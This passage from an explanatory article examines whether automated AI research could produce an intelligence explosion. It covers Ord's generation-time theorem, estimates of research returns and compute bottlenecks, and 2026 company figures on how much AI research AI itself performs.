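Starting from 10, *A* passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at all times. Such an equation could arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

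Moravec had found almost the same equation in 2003, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred growth of this kind. Although Kurzweil is famous for predicting a "technological singularity", he didn't expect a mathematical one, and Ord quotes his remark that it is hard to explain "infinite knowledge" from "a finite world". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, assumes that computing speed is proportional to knowledge and that the resources spent on computing grow exponentially, so knowledge grows as the exponential of an exponential. The second exponential comes entirely from the growth in resources, and if they were constant, knowledge would grow at an ordinary exponential rate.

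In models where improvement is continuous, this in-between kind of growth occurs only through something close to a coincidence. Ord's main result is that it becomes normal once the model includes the time a real improvement loop takes.

### Why real loops move in steps

In a continuous equation, even the smallest improvement immediately helps with the next one, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI system before the system's extra ability can go into research. Ord compares this process to audio feedback, in which a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the microphone stood 30 metres from the speaker, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to reach it and the volume would rise in steps. With AI, each step may last months or years.

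Ord therefore counts trips round the loop. If $A_n$ is the ability after *n* trips, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

where *f* is the improvement that a system of a given ability can make. Take $f(A) = A^2$ and start at 1. The continuous equation with the same *f* reaches infinity at *t* = 1. If each step takes one unit of time, the stepped version has only got to 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is extremely fast, but it never reaches infinity. Before any given date it has taken a finite number of steps, and each of them added a finite amount. Making *f* larger doesn't help.

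Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps get shorter. Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the *generation time*, $T_n$, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generations last a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. But it isn't enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. If the generations last a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, ten of them take 2.9 years and a million take 14.4 years. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any given date.

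Ord's theorem states exactly when the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Both of these must hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_n \text{ grows without bound}$$

To prove this, first suppose the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If instead $A_n$ never passes some ceiling, even infinitely many generations leave it below the ceiling. But if the generation times have a finite sum and $A_n$ grows without bound, every generation finishes before one fixed date, and for any level of ability, some generation passes it before then.

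A surplus on one condition can't make up for a shortfall on the other. Ord gives two examples, which look odd with numbers in them:

- In one loop, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, and each generation multiplies *A* by $2^{A}$. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth generation, after about two years, brings it to a number with 620 digits. It never reaches infinity.
- In the other, the *n*th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This loop does reach infinity, after about 101 years. But its first million generations take 13 and a half years and raise *A* by only about 14.

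There is more reason to fear the first loop. The theorem is about whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which has little bearing on how dangerous it is in the first few years.

The theorem also implies that intelligence in Chalmers's chain of machines grows without bound even if the gains shrink as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, intelligence would reach infinity in two years. But it would not yet have doubled by the 600th generation, which would have to last less than 10⁻¹⁸⁰ of a year, too short to train anything.

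Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also falls in an explosion. A loop can have a steady generation time while its doubling time heads for zero, if each generation brings more doublings than the one before. The table above lists doubling times, and at *r* = 1.25 the nineteenth doubling would take just under a month. If laboratories still needed a month to train a system, the continuous equation would by then include help from successors that nobody had finished building. The equation would fail at about that point, but efficiency would already have risen about 260,000-fold, if a gain that large is possible.

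Ord thinks that the generation time has a floor. Some loops are short: an AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the instructions and tools around it, in seconds. But those loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so they soon run out of improvements while the model stays the same. A better way of training models from scratch takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips might take decades. He sketches an explosion in phases:

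1. AI ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability levels off as it nears some ceiling.

Suppose that each generation is 50% better than the last, and that automation cuts the generation time from a year to a month and no further. Ability that used to grow 1.5-fold a year would then grow about 130-fold a year, but it would never become infinite at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity in finite time. Ord has made an explosion look much less likely in that strict sense, but not in the usual sense of years of progress taking months. He says that a constant tenfold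 speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would already bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, along with many of the dangers.

### Software, chips and money together

The derivation of *r* held the stock of chips fixed, as a software intelligence explosion requires. With *r* below 1, the software loop slows down, but AI could also increase the stock of chips. AI that can do research on algorithms may also help design and make chips, and the income from AI can pay for more chip design and production.

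Two feedback loops can speed up together even if neither can sustain itself alone. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces 0.8 doublings of AI software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Each loop alone dies out because it produces less than one doubling. But the size of the AI workforce is software efficiency times computing power, so each doubling of research effort produces 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and the combined loop speeds up.

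Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for explosive growth in an economy with many research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Their model combines technological feedback, as in the example, with economic feedback, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In everyday terms, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

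In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has automated all software research but just 5% of the work in other sectors, so the rest of the economy could look much as it does now. The model reaches a singularity within six years, counted from when AI can do all software research. Ord's theorem applies here too. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a loop that includes building one could not repeat infinitely often in six years. The date is best read as the time by which growth would have gone beyond what the model can describe.

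They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough. Chollet would probably reply that the whole dispute is over whether it will, since the model can only show how quickly automation would have to clear each bottleneck.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for improving software, 65% for improving chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are its researchers' judgements, not results of a model. The chip production loop is probably the slowest because it needs new factories, which outsiders could watch being built. The software loop is the least likely to sustain acceleration, but it could leave less time to react because it could run inside one company's existing data centres.

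### What the equations leave out

In the Jones-type models, *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. A thousandfold gain gives a laboratory a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as before. Ord says that this describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and does not model the real intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because at every point the AI researchers could also work on becoming cleverer. But the model may overestimate progress by assuming that enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

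Adding researchers also helps less if they get in one another's way. Jones's λ allows for crowding, but it is a constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether there are ten of them or ten billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

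Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, adds an input he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows researchers to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for running teams of AI agents is one example. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. If those means improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

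Solomonoff had suspected the opposite. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine *n* times as large should do much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts can share everything they know, while two scientists can only talk. Trammell partly agrees. Because AI copies share code and notes easily, he expects that replacing people with machines could bring a large one-time gain in how many researchers can work together. But he also thinks that copies of one model make similar mistakes, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Trammell's argument seems stronger to me, because some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones however well the researchers communicate. This is also one reason to expect Ord's floor on generation time.

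The constants in these models may change over time. Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback loop as a chain of links and multiply the strengths of the links to get the strength of the loop. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises an AI's abilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in those abilities speeds up research by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The loop weakens if any link does, which could happen if the AI lacks the judgement to choose good experiments, or if compute or good training data run short. So a loop that speeds up this year may slow down next year. They also consider an AI that gets rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at the tasks that matter to everyone else.

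Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord notes that *time horizon*, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, behaves somewhat like this. It is the length of task, counted in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas.

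None of these modellers expects real ability to go to infinity. Ord treats the date at which a model reaches infinity as a sign that something the model omits must take over before then, much as physicists do. That might be a limit on intelligence itself, or a limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the training data. Two explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and a forecaster can't assume that either would end in something close to a perfect mind.

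This makes it hard to spot an explosion as it begins. Whether a loop reaches infinity depends on its behaviour all the way up, and measurements cover only a short stretch. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, a growth rate that keeps rising means the measure will become infinite at some finite date. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow about 310-fold by the end of the year and never reach infinity. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but he would also measure generation times. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report them, both for training a model from scratch and for the later stage of training by reward.

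## Estimates from past AI progress

A fully automated software loop speeds up only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody has yet handed all of AI research to machines, so researchers estimate *r* from the years in which people did the work. They compare how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both grew at steady rates, Jones's equation reduces to a ratio:

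$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}$$

Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years, while the compute they need for a given result halves every year. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling of research, and *r* is 2.

The ratio can mislead if the rates are not steady. A young field may progress quickly for a few years on easy discoveries. A ratio taken then will be too high, because progress would have slowed even if research effort had kept growing at the same rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat the ratio as good for rough estimates only and prefer statistical methods that allow for random jumps in progress.

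The best-known figures on how ideas are getting harder to find come from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found research productivity falling sharply wherever they looked.

The need for more researchers does not rule out an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, transistor density doubled about twenty times over roughly four decades, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings. By this rough estimate, *r* for chips was nearly 5. There was no explosion because people did the research, and the number of chip designers did not double whenever the number of transistors did.

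### The published estimates

Estimates of *r* for AI software are much lower, and most are close to 1. Tadepalli collects several, including two from researchers at Forethought. One is by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who give only a range, and the other is by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates for language models.

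| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | none | 1–4 |

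The chess estimate uses Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. Each version's playing strength is on record, so researchers can calculate how much less computing a new version needs to match an old one. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement over many years. They point out that the chess data are much better, and chess gives the only central estimate below 1. But a chess program is very different from a language model, and the range for chess extends above 1.

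Researchers also have to decide whose work counts as input. For chess, they could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field the narrower group often grows far faster because it starts small, and faster growth in input means a lower *r*. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing and deep learning. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, a shortcut past some of a network's layers that computer vision researchers made popular and transformers now use.

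It is unclear whether these input measures are informative. Erdil and colleagues suggest that a measure of research effort should at least explain past progress better than the assumption that research effort has no effect. Often none of the available measures does. The individual exponents also look wrong. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ, the exponent for crowding, average 1.40 across their three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They concede that this is unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ and β separately.

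The most serious problem is that the stock of chips grew enormously over the same years, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They attributed 2,700-fold of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves only about a 2.6-fold gain from other changes.

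Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, including better tools for it to use. Nobody knows whether the errors in the two directions cancel out.

### Can better researchers make up for scarce chips?

Research needs compute as well as staff, and Ho and Whitfill tried to account for both using OpenAI figures for 2022 to 2025. They estimated that compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, where 0.69 means one doubling a year. Compute took about two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight, which puts growth in research input at about 1.15. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so *r* is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

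Automation would add AI researchers but no chips. If researchers count for a third of research input and chips for the rest, a thousandfold increase in researchers with the same chips would raise that input only tenfold. Ho and Whitfill say that every estimate of *r* should then be cut to a third of its value. This lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07.

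The cut assumes that researchers can partly stand in for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far they can. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. This measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

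They got opposite answers from two versions of the same model:

| What researchers need besides their own labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| Experiments near the scale of the leading models | −0.10 (in effect zero) | Labour can't replace experiments |

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms spent a growing share of their research money on it, as firms do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of an experiment on the same scale as the leading models rose faster than wages. By that measure, the firms were spending a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which is what happens when an input can't be replaced.

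If σ is above 1, the fixed stock of chips does not stop the loop, and a software explosion again depends on whether *r* exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which they consider implausible.

Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs. But always being able to use experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size wouldn't help much. Researchers could run a thousand times as many, but with the chips fixed, the number would then stay constant, because better algorithms make the full-size model more ambitious at the same rate as they reduce the compute each experiment needs. To keep accelerating,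 AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller tests.

The statistics don't settle which version is right. If raw compute were all that mattered, taking the size of training runs into account should have left the estimate of 2.58 unchanged, but it collapsed. That favours the version with frontier experiments, though its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a firm could run never changed. They say that the raw-compute result survives all their checks, but the estimate drops below 1, to 0.89, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

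### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that in the standard model enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

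Neither is enough alone. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the number of human researchers that the AI running on the laboratory's chips is worth, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Research capacity, counted in human researchers, can't exceed either of two limits:

$$L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent in the second limit about 2.6.

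If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its AI can do half of the tasks, it never gets more than about 5,900 researchers' worth of work, however cheap the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If the AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit set by the remaining human work rises to about 370,000. But if the chips can run only 5,000 AI researchers, the greater capability only spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the laboratory gets 6,000 researchers' worth of work.

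An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. The number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research is the *efficiency returns*, and the number of times the limit doubles is the *capability returns*. The lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up. Full automation is not necessary, so long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

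Tadepalli estimates both from six inputs. The growth rates are on the same scale as before, where 0.69 is one doubling a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Weighted average of four published rates |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Headcounts at leading companies |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's tests since 2023 |
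| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Comparison with growth in training compute |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Times that skilled people took on 96 tasks |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Borrowed from a model of the whole economy |

The efficiency returns are another estimate of *r*, based mainly on the cost of running AI rather than training it. They are 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

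Capability takes more work, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon at a 50% success rate, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found doubling every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then needs to know how much research time goes into long tasks, and fits a curve in which the share of work in tasks longer than *T* hours falls in proportion to $T^{-k}$. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that was still left to people. The capability returns are

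$$\frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

where the 0.46 removes the part of the growth that came from larger training runs.

This figure is based on very few observations. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, where the curve begins, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the curve begins at one hour instead, *k* falls to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If extra work on one task can't make up at all for less work on another, the returns fall to about 1.3. They stay above 1 under either pessimistic assumption alone, but fall to about 0.5 under both.

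The efficiency returns have no such margin. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of how much less compute open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and a sixth each to three studies of training. The science-test study alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Taken individually, the training studies would give 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest figure is from the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale.

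To test how the uncertainty affects the conclusion, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency did but capability did not, and in the remaining 7%, neither did. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published estimates, and he says it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Those estimates are noisy, come from different periods and describe the past.

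The draws are more useful for identifying which input is most important to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would together remove only 24%.

The model also leaves out the need for compute in experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. All its chips run AI researchers. If growth in research input included compute for experiments, at the 1.15 that the OpenAI figures give, the efficiency returns would be 0.80 and the loop would slow down. The model could also underestimate the speed-up, because it treats an AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue as just a more efficient worker.

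### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Besides diminishing returns and scarce compute, Chan and colleagues list three other things that could slow the loop, one of which is data. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of progress, and people may have little to teach a system that outperforms them. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by having a model make many attempts and a computer check which ones work. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training recipe and measure the result. In biology the check is often a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so AI might become much better at improving AI well before it makes similar progress in medicine.

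Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most past progress in software came from better data. But they add that AI could improve the data, by filtering it or writing new problems to train on.

Some research tasks may also prove hard to automate. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on this, mainly the theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation can overcome such bottlenecks. The capability returns of 3.45 come closest to a measurement. But METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work because they have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context. Deciding what a laboratory should work on next year has none of these features, so a model could keep doubling its time horizon on METR's tasks without getting much better at such decisions.

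The largest training runs now last three months or more, which sets a minimum generation time unless developers find a way round it. They can keep improving one model after its main training run instead of starting again, or train more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far either method can go.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

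Chan and colleagues use the historical estimates to estimate how quickly progress could speed up once AI does all of the research. They average the exponents that Ho and Whitfill found, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In the standard equation, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, or $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

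For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency must double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. The compute needed to train a model to a given level now halves about every 4.5 months through better software, so they take that as the length of the first doubling:

$$4.5 \times \left(1 + 0.76 + 0.76^2 + \cdots + 0.76^8\right) \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

After about a year and a half, then, progress would run ten times as fast as today.

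The arithmetic is right, but λ = 1.40 is unrealistic according to its source. If λ is 1, the maximum in Jones's model, and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. If λ is ½, it takes nearly four, and by then AI would have to be 17 million times as efficient as at the start, which may be impossible.

Chan and colleagues also assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth two of the old ones, that *r* stays constant through a 500-fold gain in efficiency, and that neither data nor compute runs short. The ninth doubling would have to happen in about two weeks, far less time than a large training run takes now. Their assumption that progress starts at today's pace is cautious, however, because replacing a few thousand people with the equivalent of millions could produce a large jump in pace on the first day.

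The assumption about compute matters most. If chips count for two-thirds of research input, as in the OpenAI figures, the exponent 0.39 becomes −0.54, and each doubling takes about 1.46 times as long as the one before. The same nine doublings would then take over 23 years.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out which is nearer the truth. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and count the improvements each group finds, or check whether the algorithms that do best in small training runs still do best in large ones. The largest runs would have to be as big as those used to train the leading models, so only a few companies could carry out the full test.

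## Measurements inside AI companies, and expert judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI, both large enough to run Ho and Whitfill's experiments, have published figures that are easier to collect, on how much of their own research AI already does. Most date from June to November 2026. They show AI taking over the work quickly, but a company can hand a great deal of work to AI without its models improving any faster.

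### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes most of the company's code. Its share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures Chan and colleagues take from Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the September share above 90%.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so models from one family both did the research and judged who had led it.

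OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

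The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study.

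| Kind of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they handed over harder tasks instead, the figures would understate the agents' improvement.

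METR's time horizons come from outside the companies and put very different models on one scale. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 (2019) could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) could do tasks that take about three hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, reached at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in a January update, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

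Until 2024 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, much more slowly than it does now. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that growth will slow again once training by reward takes up a sizable part of the companies' compute spending, because spending on it can then no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

METR's tasks have clear goals, but a researcher also has to choose what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them, so the score depends more on judgement than on programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

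The result bears on whether a shortage of chips would stop a software intelligence explosion. A researcher who needs less than half the compute to learn the same thing partly makes up for missing experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case assumes better researchers can't do. However, the result covers only eight tasks, and the experiments were presumably far smaller than the runs that train leading models. An internal Anthropic test offers similar evidence. It measured whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

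Researchers at OpenAI still think they choose research directions better than their agents do, but one told the company they were not at all sure this would stay true for long.

### Why more AI work is not yet faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated the effect on research, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is the easiest to doubt, since an AI can easily write long code. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported over 45 times the 2024 level per engineer. The baselines differ, but research can hardly have sped up in proportion in three months.

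Anthropic's staff also have to review the code, and according to The Decoder, human review had become the new bottleneck by June. At OpenAI, researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. High-level planning made up a very small part of the text OpenAI's agents produced. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

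People also supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the main training run, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said a person came up with the main idea, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

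Staff estimate much larger gains in their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because staff answered with little effort and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

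Experts also disagree on how to convert such answers into progress. Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain in staff productivity, but estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers about fivefold would be enough.

OpenAI asked a better question. It surveyed 101 research staff on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Suppose that compute counts for two-thirds of research input and people for one-third, as in the OpenAI spending figures that Ho and Whitfill used. Losing 30% of the compute then leaves

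$$0.7^{2/3} \approx 0.79$$

of the original input, so agents that exactly make up for the loss raise output by about 27%. Losing 40% of the people leaves $0.6^{1/3} \approx 0.84$, which implies a gain of about 19%. The question was hypothetical, and the spending shares may have changed, but two answers about quite different sacrifices give similar results, and both are a long way from twelvefold.

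There is another reason for caution about companies' figures on themselves. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

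### The threshold and the missing data

Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold as *self-sustaining acceleration*, when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their chain of links, this means a loop with a strength of at least 1. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, wrote in September that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

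The published figures can't test this, because the outside inputs are still growing. Measuring the loop would require knowing how companies divide their research budgets among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research, and outsiders don't have that breakdown.

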